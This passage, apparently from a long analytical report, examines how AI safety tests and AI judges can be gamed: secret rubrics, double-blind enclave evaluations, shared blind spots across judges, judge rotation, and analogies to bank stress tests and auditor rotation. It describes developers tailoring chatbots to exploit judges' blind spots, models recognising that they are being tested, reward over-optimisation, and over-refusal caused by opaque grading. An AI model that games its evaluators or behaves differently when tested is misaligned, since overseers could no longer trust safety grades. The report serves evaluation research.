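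A tester may also be able to get balanced effort without secrecy. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a more complicated published pay scheme could match the coin toss, though they doubt that workers would understand it. A safety tester could use a fairly simple rule, announcing that it will take the geometric mean of scores across hazards, as Chen and colleagues did across benchmarks. This would discourage developers from neglecting any hazard on the list. But only uncertainty about the list would encourage developers to work on hazards that aren't on it.

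### When hiding a rule backfires

Researchers in strategic classification study decisions about people who change their behaviour to get a better result, such as loan applicants. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the "price of opacity" as

error rate when applicants must guess the rule − error rate when they know it

A positive price means secrecy makes the decisions worse. This can happen when the bank has already allowed for gaming. Suppose applicants will repay only if their true credit score is 60 or more, and anyone can easily inflate their score by up to 10 points. The bank therefore sets its threshold at 70. If applicants know this, everyone with a true score of 60 or more inflates it to 70 if necessary and gets a loan. Nobody else can reach 70, so the bank makes no mistakes.

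Now suppose the bank hides the threshold and applicants guess 69. Those with true scores between 60 and 69 inflate their scores to exactly 69, and the bank rejects them all. Those between 69 and 70 think they already qualify, so they do nothing and fail too. A one-point error in the guess makes the bank reject every good applicant in the ten-point range from 60 to 70.

Ghalme and colleagues found a large price of opacity in some experiments with real loan data, but in other cases it was negative, meaning that secrecy helped. They also found that secrecy can do the most harm to people with few social connections, because they have fewer friends' results to learn from. Small AI developers could be in the same position if large ones have more contact with the tester.

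The same kind of mistake could happen with a safety judge. If a tester expects every developer to add disclaimers and so sets a strict threshold, a careful developer who doesn't know about the disclaimer rule may get a worse grade than a careless one who does.

Secrecy can also cause trouble when a rule keeps changing. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers applicants who can see only past rules and respond to a weighted average of them. They still game the rule, but the decision-maker can no longer predict how. In one of the paper's results, the upper bound on the decision-maker's mistakes rises by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how long applicants remember old rules. If γ is 0.9, the bound is ten times higher.

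There are options between full publication and complete secrecy. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) reviews models in which applicants see a distorted version of the rule or a sample of past decisions. Publishing a rubric with a few graded examples would be a similar compromise for a safety judge.

Bank regulation offers a close comparison. The US Federal Reserve tests whether large banks could survive a severe recession, and for years it kept parts of its models secret. According to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), the former Fed governor Daniel Tarullo warned in 2016 that "full disclosure would permit firms to game the system" by taking risks that the models missed. Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, agree that revealing the models leads to gaming, but they show that secrecy can make banks avoid socially useful investments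 for fear of failing. The regulator can counter this by making the test easier, though some disclosure may still be best.

The equivalent for a chatbot is refusing too much. A developer who doesn't know where a judge draws the line on medical questions can lower the risk of crossing it by having the system refuse most of them, including how to treat a burn.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind test

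In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a way to keep test items secret even from the company whose model is being tested. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the aim as ending a trade-off in which either the tester hands over its prompts or the developer hands over its model. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models. AVERI, a nonprofit that audits AI systems, tested it on AILuminate prompts. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it separately on its own prompts about harmful content in the Singaporean context.

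Both tests ran in a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Each chip contains a secret key from the manufacturer, which the enclave uses to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side can check the fingerprint before sending anything in. Google then sent the model and the tester sent the prompts, both encrypted. In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, the code runs only after both sides approve it.

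| | Google DeepMind | AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Model's internal settings | Yes | No |
| Test prompts | No | Yes |
| Model's answers | No | Yes |
| Hazard categories and criteria | Yes, because MLCommons publishes them | Yes |

OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the PySyft software, confirms in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. The AILuminate prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, so no earlier test could have leaked them.

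The protection was incomplete. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that AVERI couldn't inspect some of Google's proprietary code and accepted this. Outsiders also can't fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to check that it matches the published source. Google owned the model and the cloud computers, and its services verified the enclave's signed report. AVERI therefore had to trust Google more than the ideal design requires, though much less than if it had sent the prompts to Google's ordinary service. The pilot was still a considerable advance on an earlier trial in 2024, which had used only public material (the old model GPT-2 and five test questions).

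The enclave would stop a developer from training on the prompts or writing special answers to them, but not from tailoring a model to a known kind of judge. Google knew the hazard categories and criteria before the test, as any developer would, and could have trained the model to add disclaimers without seeing the official prompts, though there is no evidence that it did. AVERI's staff evaluated the answers, so blind spots in an AI judge weren't an issue in this pilot. If a tester put a well-known AI judge in the enclave, a developer could train on that judge beforehand and submit a system that already exploited its blind spots. Hidden prompts also don't prevent evaluation awareness, because a model may recognize a prompt as a test even if its developer has never seen it.

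But enclaves could help with cloaking. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could prove which model a tester had examined without revealing the model. If the developer used similar hardware after release, buyers could check that they were getting the model that was tested.

### Secrets that a model can guess

Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, call secrets that are easy to guess "predictable secrets". Their examples come from search, where human assessors may write an answer key or grading rubric and withhold it from the systems under test. If a language model can work out what the assessors wrote, a system can include it in its answers, and the secret no longer protects the test. This can happen without intent to cheat, as when Crucible guessed some of the questions in its hidden answer key.

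Dietz and colleagues suggest measuring the problem by asking a model to predict the secret, or by calculating the probability the model assigns to its exact wording. The second method could understate the risk for a rubric, because a developer needs only the rubric's meaning. For example, a model that gives each word of a 12-word sentence an 80 percent chance will produce the exact sentence only about 7 percent of the time.

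A tester can also replace the real secret with a guess and see whether the ranking of systems changes. For a safety judge, the tester would ask a model to write a rubric from a short public description of the benchmark, then grade every chatbot with both that rubric and the real one. If the rankings hardly differed, hiding the real rubric would have achieved little.

Many safety rubrics would probably fail this check. If asked how a cautious grader would treat medical advice, most language models would soon mention disclaimers and doctors. Dietz and colleagues recommend secrets that are complex and varied enough to resist guessing. This suits test items, since a tester can think up endless situations, but it works less well for a rubric because an honest developer can't be expected to satisfy criteria that nobody could have guessed. The reasons that make a rubric sensible also make it predictable,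 so there is little to lose by publishing it.

The judge model is harder to guess because its blind spots come from accidents of training rather than from any principle a developer could work out. Dietz and colleagues advise organizers to conceal both the judge's identity and its instructions. But related models may share some blind spots, so a developer could still practise on a popular model and hope the hidden judge resembles it.

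### Who checks a secret judge?

Outside researchers find many of a judge's mistakes. Eiras and colleagues could measure ShieldGemma's error rate because anyone can download the model. Nobody outside MLCommons and its partners can run the same experiment on AILuminate's evaluators. Keeping a judge secret therefore hides its blind spots from researchers who would report them, as well as from developers who would exploit them. Google's secrecy about its ranking signals had a similar drawback.

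Secrecy also makes appeals difficult. AILuminate's judge deliberately errs towards marking harmless answers as violations, so a developer with a disappointing grade may have a fair complaint. To make its case, the developer would need to see the prompts, its answers and the verdicts, and the tester couldn't safely use those prompts again. A tester with a large reserve of prompts can disclose some in a dispute, but one with 300 would soon run out.

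*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) for an international network of government testers, recommends that evaluators share enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use their results. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks can reduce public accountability.

The Federal Reserve's experience suggests that secrecy becomes harder to defend as more depends on the result. Its stress tests help determine how much capital large banks must hold. Hintze (2026) traces the recent policy change to a 2024 lawsuit over the opaque models and their volatile results. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve Board (2025) invited public comment on the models and proposed a permanent disclosure process. The vote was 6 to 1, according to GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models*, and critics feared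 that publication would invite gaming. In February the Board (2026) kept the existing capital requirements until 2027 so that it could first revise the models in response to comments. Developers can ignore a voluntary safety grade, but if a regulator made it a condition of sale, they would probably demand the same openness that the banks did.

Technology can provide some of the benefits of publishing the judge while keeping it secret. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes using secure enclaves to run AI models that assess applications for public money. The enclave's signed record could show an applicant that the approved model and instructions had produced the score. A safety tester could use the same method to prove that it had graded every developer with the same judge. This would rule out favouritism in the choice of judge, but it wouldn't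 show that the judge's verdicts were right. To check the verdicts, independent researchers would need confidential access to the judge and a sample of its verdicts, and the freedom to publish the error rates they find.

Anyone with access could also leak the secret. Developers' staff sit on the working groups for AILuminate, although Trask and colleagues report that the prompts weren't shared broadly with the members. People also change jobs, and a company that sells private evaluations to developers may use similar methods in its public tests. An insider gains more from knowing the secret when fewer other people know it. If one developer has learned a judge's details, replacing the judge may damage the ranking less than continuing to rely on its secrecy.

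## Does grading with several different judges help?

A developer who finds one judge's blind spot can exploit it only if the other judges grading the system miss the same outputs. Using several judges therefore helps to the extent that they make different mistakes, though the benefit also depends on how the tester combines their verdicts.

### Combining the verdicts

Suppose three judges each miss 20 percent of unsafe outputs and wrongly flag 10 percent of safe ones, and their errors are independent. The tester can choose how many judges must flag an output before it fails.

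| An output fails if | Unsafe outputs missed | Safe outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The only judge flags it | 20% | 10% |
| Any of three judges flags it | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| At least two of three flag it | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three flag it | 48.8% | 0.1% |

If any one judge can fail an output, an unsafe output passes only when all three judges miss it, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. But this rule also fails more than a quarter of safe outputs, because each one has to pass all three judges. A majority vote makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single judge, but it misses far more unsafe outputs than the any-judge rule.

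The tester has similar choices when judges give scores instead of verdicts. Suppose three judges rate the safety of one answer 9, 9 and 3 out of 10, and that of another 6, 6 and 6. Ranking by average score puts the first answer ahead, 7 to 6. Ranking by lowest score puts the second ahead, 6 to 3, because one judge found something seriously wrong with the first. As a compromise, the tester can subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average.

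When unsafe answers are rare, false alarms from the any-judge rule can make a grade badly wrong, even though the rule looks like the natural choice for safety. Suppose AILuminate's reference system gives unsafe answers 1.6 percent of the time and the chatbot being graded against it does so 5 percent of the time. The true ratio is 3.1, which is a Poor grade. With the any-judge rule from the table, the measured rates would be 28.3 and 30.7 percent, and the chatbot would get a Good for a ratio of 1.09. With a majority vote, the rates would be 4.2 and 7.1 percent, and it would get a Fair for a ratio of 1.7.

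Ghosh and colleagues argue that the reference system largely corrects for false alarms, because the same evaluators grade it with the same bias. This would be true if false alarms multiplied both systems' rates by the same factor, but in the example they add roughly the same amount to each. That pulls the ratio towards 1 and makes a bad chatbot look average. A lower false-alarm rate would distort the grade less, but in the same direction.

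### The arithmetic of a shared blind spot

The figure of 0.8 percent depends on the judges' errors being independent. Suppose instead that half of each judge's misses come from a blind spot that all three have. One unsafe output in ten then gets past every judge. Each judge also misses one in nine of the remaining outputs, independently of the others, so the share that all three miss is

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101

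or about 10 percent, nearly 13 times as many as before. More judges with the same blind spot could never bring this below 10 percent, and they would keep adding false alarms. Ten judges with independent false alarms would flag 65 percent of safe outputs.

Training a system on the judges' verdicts makes their shared blind spot matter more. Suppose an untrained system produces 1,000 unsafe outputs. The three judges catch 899 of them and miss 101, including 100 in the shared blind spot. Training discourages the outputs the judges catch but not the ones they miss. If it removes nine-tenths of the outputs they catch, about 90 of those remain, along with the same 101 they miss. The system is much safer than before, but the judges now miss 53 percent of its unsafe outputs instead of 10 percent. Training could also make the missed outputs more common if they score better than honest refusals.

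In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about AI systems that do safety research. They expect that optimizing these systems for human approval will concentrate their errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They also warn that people can draw the wrong conclusion from correct evidence if they misjudge how far the pieces depend on one another.

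Of safe outputs, 72.9 percent pass all three judges. A tester who assumes the judges' errors are independent will calculate that only 0.8 percent of unsafe outputs do, and that three passes therefore multiply the odds that an output is safe by 91. Because the judges share a blind spot, the correct multiplier is about 7.

### How accurate are AILuminate's evaluators?

AILuminate uses several evaluators, "like a jury", partly because a single evaluator might favour systems from its own developer. Ghosh and colleagues consider evaluator error the largest source of uncertainty in the scores. The closest published error rates come from a related test of how well chatbots resist jailbreaks.

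*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that its group of evaluators passed 16.4 percent of unsafe answers and flagged 37.9 percent of safe ones, the best balance among the groups tried. An earlier version had rates of 17.1 and 29.7 percent, which MLCommons described as not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions. The new evaluators missed about as many unsafe answers and flagged more safe ones, though the two versions used different prompts and attacks. Answers to jailbreaks are harder to judge than ordinary ones because they may be in code or take the form of a story. AILuminate's main safety test may therefore have lower error rates.

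The 37.9 percent can't apply to the whole jailbreak benchmark. If it did, a chatbot that gave only safe answers would have a violation rate of 37.9 percent, but the eight systems in the benchmark averaged 18.65 percent under attack and 11.08 percent without an attack. A likely explanation is that the 859 answers used to measure the error rates included more difficult cases, while many answers in the full test were plain refusals. The evaluators' accuracy in the full test is therefore unknown.

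The human labels are imperfect too. Nine people labelled the same 40 answers and agreed closely on which were unsafe, with a reliability score of 0.88, but only one person labelled each of the remaining answers.

The jailbreak evaluators are specialists that work in sequence instead of simply voting. They first look for a refusal and decode any disguised text. They then score separately whether the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gives practical help. The highest score on either question normally fails the answer, so this part resembles the any-judge rule. But a clear refusal counts as safe without further scoring, so the specialists don't check one another's work as three full judges do. An answer that the first step mistakes for a refusal would presumably pass, even if the later steps would have caught it.

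The benchmark's results also omit one of its twelve attacks because of a limitation in the evaluators. Outsiders can't measure how many misses the evaluators share, since their identities are secret.

### How alike are different models' errors?

Most AI judges are language models that learned from much of the same text, so their errors are likely to overlap somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

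Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although they had no publicly known connection. Testers who choose the best model from each of three companies may therefore get less variety than they expect.

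A tester can't use these percentages directly in the calculation for safety judges. A judge that must answer "safe" or "unsafe" has only one way to be wrong, so two judges that are both wrong about an output always agree. The tester needs to know how often both are wrong about the same output. Some wrong answers to multiple-choice questions are also more plausible than others, which would produce agreement even between models with little else in common.

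Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that is closer to what a tester needs:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In the example with the shared blind spot, any two judges agree on 82 percent of unsafe outputs. Judges with the same accuracy and independent errors would agree on 68 percent, so the similarity is (0.82 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.44. The full version of the measure, from Goel and colleagues, also accounts for each model's confidence in its answers.

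Researchers had nine judge models decide, without an answer key, whether 39 models had answered knowledge questions correctly. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher scores were deserved, because more accurate models tended to resemble the judges more. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen judge rated 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's. The Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51 percent correct compared with the Qwen model's 41 percent.

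A judge can therefore favour a system it had no part in building. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so this problem may get worse as testers switch to better judges.

A judge's treatment of its own answers is less predictable. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers of about equal quality. They counted how often a model chose its own answer whichever answer came first, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a given answer when both came from other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1 percent of the time, against a baseline of 43.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3 percent of the time, against a baseline of 42.2 percent.

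Seventeen of the 20 models had a significant bias. Eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. More capable models weren't reliably fairer. Adding a judge from each large developer would therefore not make the biases cancel neatly. The results depend on using two other AI models to decide which answers were equally good. If those two overrated Claude's style, Claude would appear to undervalue its own work. Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by 31.5 percent on average by having judges compare the answers on five separate qualities and then take a majority vote.

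None of these studies measured how often different safety judges miss the same unsafe outputs. Their results suggest that the judges' errors are probably not independent, but the fraction of misses they share could be small or large.

### Training a system on several judges

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) studied groups of reward models, the judges that supply scores during training. It compared three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. A group almost always gave better results than a single reward model, as measured by a larger reward model whose scores were treated as correct.

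When the researchers generated many answers and kept the best-scoring one, taking the lowest of the judges' scores or penalizing disagreement between judges prevented over-optimization. Averaging the scores did not when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement reduced over-optimization, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

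Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that groups of separately pretrained reward models did better than groups whose members differed only in the random starting point of their final training. Both did better than a single reward model. But even the separately pretrained models had errors in common, and the language models learned to exploit them.

A 2026 proof explains why. In the standard set-up that Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, analyse, ideal training multiplies the probability of each answer by

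e^(score/λ)

and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose λ is 1 and one judge overrates a bad answer by 3 points. If the developer trains on that judge alone, the error multiplies the answer's weight by e³, or about 20. If the developer averages that judge with two accurate ones, the error shrinks to 1 point and the factor to 2.7. But if all three judges overrate the answer by 3 points, the average is still 3 points too high and the factor is 20 again. Halving λ would raise it to about 400.

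Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the judges' errors average out to zero, training on a large enough group of judges gives the same result as training on a perfect judge. Errors that all the judges share don't average out, however large the group is. Taking the lowest score wouldn't remove shared errors either. In the example, even the lowest of the three scores is 3 points too high.

### Can a developer copy the whole group?

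Dietz objects to groups of judges because developers can build several judges into their systems as easily as one. This is largely right when the judges are public. Running three judges costs about three times as much as running one, and a large developer can afford that. There may also be cheaper ways to get the same effect. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that a single reward model with three separate scoring layers performed about as well as three complete models.

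But the 2023 experiments show that fewer bad answers survive training when a developer copies a group of judges instead of one, because the system has to satisfy all of them. A tester may welcome developers training on a varied group, as long as the tester doesn't then treat that group's approval as independent evidence.

A secret group of judges, such as the jailbreak benchmark's evaluators, is harder to copy. An imperfect copy may be of limited use, as it was for the TREC 2026 entry that relied on its own UMBRELA judges.

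A safety developer with an imperfect copy might do better, though. A system trained on a group of public judges learns to exploit mainly the blind spots they all share, and a secret judge built from similar models is more likely to have those too. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, answers trained for one judge also fooled another. Secrecy therefore protects least against shared blind spots, which grading with a group of judges can't fix either.

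The objection is a good reason to keep at least one judge that developers can't train on. In the earlier example, 101 of the trained system's unsafe outputs got past all three judges. A fourth judge that independently missed 20 percent would catch about 81 of them, but a judge with the same blind spot as the others would catch only about one.

### What would make judges really different?

A tester should choose judges that rarely all miss the same unsafe outputs, even if some are less accurate individually. Suppose the tester adds a fourth judge to the three with the shared blind spot. If it has the same blind spot and misses 20 percent of unsafe outputs, like the others, the share that every judge misses stays at 10 percent. If it misses 40 percent, but independently of the others, that share falls to 4 percent. The less accurate judge is more useful here, provided it doesn't raise too many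 false alarms.

Accuracy can still matter more than variety in some settings. Kim and colleagues simulated employers using AI models to rank job applicants. The employers did best with the latest models, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of a random selection of models. However, the simulation didn't include anyone trying to exploit the errors.

To find out which kinds of unsafe output all its judges miss, a tester needs a set of outputs that people have labelled as unsafe, including some from systems trained on similar judges. Without outputs from those systems, the set may contain few examples of the kinds that judges miss and training therefore favours.

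Eisenstein and colleagues' results make choosing judges with different pretraining a reasonable place to start, but later training matters too. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a study of AI models in hiring, found that post-training may make models' errors and biases more alike, particularly on age, and recommends more varied post-training data and methods. AILuminate fine-tuned some of its evaluators on human labels from a single programme, so if the raters consistently misread a certain kind of answer, several evaluators may have learned the same mistake.

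Judges can also differ in method. One might grade the whole answer, while another extracts each piece of advice and grades it without the surrounding apologies or story. A change of tone is then less likely to fool both. The jailbreak benchmark partly does this by scoring approval and practical help separately.

But judges that apply the same rubric correctly all repeat the rubric's mistakes. A hundred judges that applied AILuminate's rubric perfectly would all pass the advice to skip blood-pressure tablets if it had a disclaimer. The advice would fail only under a different rubric, such as one that required medically trained graders to check whether it was sound. An organization rarely writes two competing rubrics for the same test, so different rubrics are more likely to come from separate institutions. Developers and buyers would then have to reconcile conflicting grades, and each institution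 would have to pay for its own prompts and human labels.

Some checks don't need an AI judge. Pharmacists could write a list of medicines that people shouldn't stop taking without advice, and a simple program could flag for review any answer that mentions one. The program would raise many false alarms and miss any medicine not on the list. But an apology or a reassuring tone wouldn't affect it, so its errors would probably have little in common with those of a language model.

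### When everyone relies on the same judge

A single judge's mistake does more damage when the whole industry repeats it. In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If all the employers use the same model, they interview the same people, and three-quarters of applicants get no interview anywhere. If 20 employers chose at random, only about 0.3 percent would get no interview. With 20 different models, about 20 percent still got none, because the models tended to agree. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but the others had no other employer to apply to.

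Users of chatbots could face a similar problem. Suppose two chatbots each give dangerous advice about a medicine 5 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, someone who asks both will get dangerous advice from both only 0.25 percent of the time. If both developers trained their systems on a judge that misses this kind of advice, the figure could be as high as 5 percent, in which case the second opinion would give no protection. It would also falsely reassure the user, because most people take agreement between two sources as a sign that both are right.

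False alarms spread in the same way. If a shared judge wrongly flags harmless answers about sexual health, developers have a reason to make every chatbot refuse those questions. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that AILuminate's prompts and guidelines follow American cultural norms and that there was no public comment period. A tester in another country might judge some answers differently, but a developer that wants one good grade for all its markets has little reason to adopt that tester's standards.

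Sharing a model also had benefits in the hiring simulation. Applicants who were hired were more likely to get a job they preferred, because the same people received several offers and could choose between them. The number of applications a person made also mattered less. Applying for 30 jobs instead of one made a person about twice as likely to be hired when employers shared a model, and seven times as likely when employers chose at random.

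The main benefit of a shared safety judge may be that a correction reaches everyone at once, but somebody has to notice the mistake first. A second judge makes mistakes easier to notice, because people can start by checking the outputs on which the two disagree.

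## Does replacing the judge from time to time help?

Replacing the judge helps if the new judge doesn't share the old one's blind spots and developers can't find out in advance which judge will grade them. But it makes scores from different years hard to compare, so a tester has to decide what to replace and how often.

### What to replace

Rotation can mean three different practices, and each disrupts a different kind of tailoring.

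| What the tester does | Tailoring this disrupts | Tailoring that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the test items | Training on known prompts, or preparing answers to them | Anything aimed at the rubric or the judge |
| Revises the same judge | Exploiting the flaws that the revision fixes | Exploiting the flaws that remain |
| Switches to an unrelated judge | Exploiting the old judge's own blind spots, or using it as a filter | Exploiting blind spots that both judges share |

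Replacing the judge would not stop a chatbot from adding a disclaimer to bad advice about blood-pressure tablets, because AILuminate's rubric allows it. The tester would have to change the rubric as well.

Revising a judge is the easiest way to deal with a known trick, but it can fail even at that. It failed when Liu and colleagues revised a judge to stop a chat model from praising its own refusals.

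### When developers learn which judge it is

If a tester announces in January that judge B will grade systems in June, developers have five months to train on judge B or on a model like it. The tester can prevent this by drawing a judge at random only after each developer has submitted a frozen system, one that it can no longer change.

Suppose the tester has four judges and a developer has time to exploit one flaw. Exploiting a flaw found in only one judge would lower the chatbot's measured violation rate by 2 percentage points under that judge and leave it unchanged under the other three. Exploiting a flaw that all four share would lower the rate by 1 point under each of them.

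| Flaw the developer exploits | Gain if it knows the judge | Expected gain if the draw comes later |
|---|---|---|
| In one judge | 2 points | 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 points |
| In all four judges | 1 point | 1 point |

Drawing the judge at random halves the developer's maximum expected gain, from 2 points to 1, and makes the shared flaw the better target. With ten judges, the expected gain from one judge's flaw would fall to 0.2 points, while a flaw shared by all ten would still yield 1 point. A developer with more time could also find a separate flaw in each of the four judges and gain 2 points whichever judge is drawn, but this would take roughly four times the work.

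The draw doesn't protect every ranking. A developer that has targeted judge A still gains the full 2 points one time in four, which is enough to overtake a chatbot that is 1 point safer. If the developer can resubmit the same system and publish only the best score, it has a 68 percent chance of drawing judge A at least once in four attempts. The tester should therefore allow one submission per round and grade every system in that round with the same judge.

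### Renewing the test items

Most research on renewal concerns test items rather than judges. In a dynamic benchmark, people look for cases that the current model gets wrong and add them to the test, developers build a new model for the enlarged test, and the process repeats. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) examines whether this keeps producing better models.

They assume that developers can always reduce the error on the current test to some level ε, and that people can then find all the remaining failures. If ε is 5 percent, the first model fails on 5 percent of cases, and those failures make up half of the second test. The second model fails on at most 5 percent of that test, so it fails on at most 10 percent of the first model's failures. Both models therefore fail together on at most 10 percent of 5 percent, or 0.5 percent, of all cases. After a third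 round, a majority vote of the three models has an error on the order of ε² instead of ε, if the original test was representative.

The guarantee then stops improving. Shirali and colleagues prove that in some situations further rounds can never bring the error below ε²/8, which is about 0.03 percent here. This happens because each new batch of cases reduces the weight of the older ones. Once the test has 20 equal batches, each is 5 percent of it, so a model can fail on a whole batch that earlier models had mastered and still meet the 5 percent standard.

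A more elaborate design runs three sequences of three rounds each and takes a majority vote of the three results. This reduces the error to the order of ε³ but requires nine consecutive rounds of data collection. The researchers knew of no real dynamic benchmark that had gone beyond 20 rounds.

They also simulated the simple design 100 times on a set of labelled photographs and 50 times on pairs of sentences. They used only examples that an existing model had classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible. In both cases the average error levelled off above zero.

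Disputed labels make the problem worse. If people label more than a share ε of cases more or less at random, no model can get those cases reliably right, so the search for failures keeps finding them, and they soon make up a substantial part of the test. This is a danger for safety tests because reasonable people disagree about, for example, how much detail a crime story may include. A tester who chooses new prompts because current chatbots fail on them could end up measuring which chatbots agree with the graders on such questions. It would help to have several people label each new item and to drop the items they disagree about.

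The theory describes developers who honestly try to give correct answers, and it includes no AI judge for them to exploit. Its warning therefore applies to tests that keep accumulating hard cases, and much less to tests that draw fresh prompts at random each year.

### What changed between Petri's versions

Petri is an example of a safety test that has been renewed. The first version had 111 seeds, which Anthropic acknowledged was too few to cover many unusual cases. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), released in January, added 70 seeds, for a total of 181, and revised the existing ones.

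The revision was mainly meant to reduce evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The auditor tended to fill gaps with implausible details, so Anthropic rewrote the seeds to give it more concrete background. Anthropic also added a realism classifier, a model that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends it back for rewriting if a real user or system would be unlikely to make it. Claude models then showed awareness of being tested less often, with a median drop of 21.7 percent with the revised seeds, 37.2 percent with the classifier and 47.3 percent with both.

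The revision also changed another score by accident. Several models seemed to take fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that some models had probably missed the temptations, because the revised seeds introduced them later and surrounded them with routine material. Anyone comparing scores from the two versions could have mistaken the change for an improvement in the models.

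In May 2026, Petri 3.0 separated the auditor from the target so that users can modify each independently. Anthropic also introduced Dish, an add-on that can test a model with the system prompt and surrounding software it would have in real use. In a related experiment, Anthropic gave the auditor real prompts, tools and code for scenarios about reward hacking. With these additions, an AI judge mistook the test transcript for the real one in 32.8 percent of comparisons, up from 4.6 percent. A realistic setting did not help much in some high-stakes scenarios because the task itself was too implausible.

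Changes to the judge have been smaller. Meridian Labs lets users add instructions to the judge's prompt, and has changed how the judge handles conversations in which the auditor went back and tried again. If the judge refuses to grade a transcript, Petri now keeps the transcript and leaves the score blank instead of crashing. Even this could affect a comparison, because the average score would look better if the judge refused to grade the most disturbing transcripts.

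These revisions made Petri a more realistic test, but they do little to stop a developer from deliberately tailoring a model to it. The seeds are public, so the developer can train on new ones as soon as they appear. Users get more protection from choosing the judge themselves, if they choose it late and don't announce their choice.

### Rotating financial auditors

Companies have decades of experience with replacing the auditors who examine them. Since 2016 the European Union has required listed companies, banks and insurers to change their audit firm, normally after ten years at most, with transitional periods for existing contracts. The firm must replace the lead partner on the audit after seven years. One argument for the rule is that a long-serving auditor becomes too trusting. Another is that managers learn to predict what the auditor will check and can hide problems elsewhere, which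 is close to tailoring.

A new audit firm seems to look at different things. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations?*, studied 6,103 annual audits in 29 European countries. Auditors must list the most significant matters in each audit, and in years without a change of firm or partner, 19 percent of those matters were new. With adjustment for differences between companies, a new partner at the same firm raised that share by 2.9 percentage points, and a new firm raised it by 18.2. Most changes of firm were among the four largest audit firms, so even a switch between similar organizations can bring a different view. By analogy, switching to an unrelated judge should reveal more than revising the existing one.

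Different topics aren't necessarily better ones, though, and the evidence on quality is divided. *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) counted 43 studies in favour of rotation, 41 against, 33 neutral and 11 with mixed results. Of the 80 studies that looked solely at changes of firm, only 28 came from places where firm rotation was mandatory. Many of the others estimated the effect of rotation from how long auditors had stayed with their clients. Studies of audit quality from countries with mandatory rotation were generally more favourable, but those from South Korea and Indonesia, which tried it and gave it up, found that it had done harm.

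Italy has required companies to change auditors periodically since 1975. Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, found that new auditors there worked 17 percent more hours than normal in the first year and charged 16 percent less, then raised their fees by more than enough to recover the discount. Outgoing auditors charged 7 percent extra in their final year. The quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later.

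A second Italian study supports rotation. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016) examined auditors who could serve three three-year terms and found the best audits in the last term, when the auditors could not be reappointed. Both studies found better work late in an auditor's tenure. If that is because auditors have learned the client's business, rotation wastes their knowledge, but if it is because they no longer need to please the client, rotation helps by ensuring that there is a last term.

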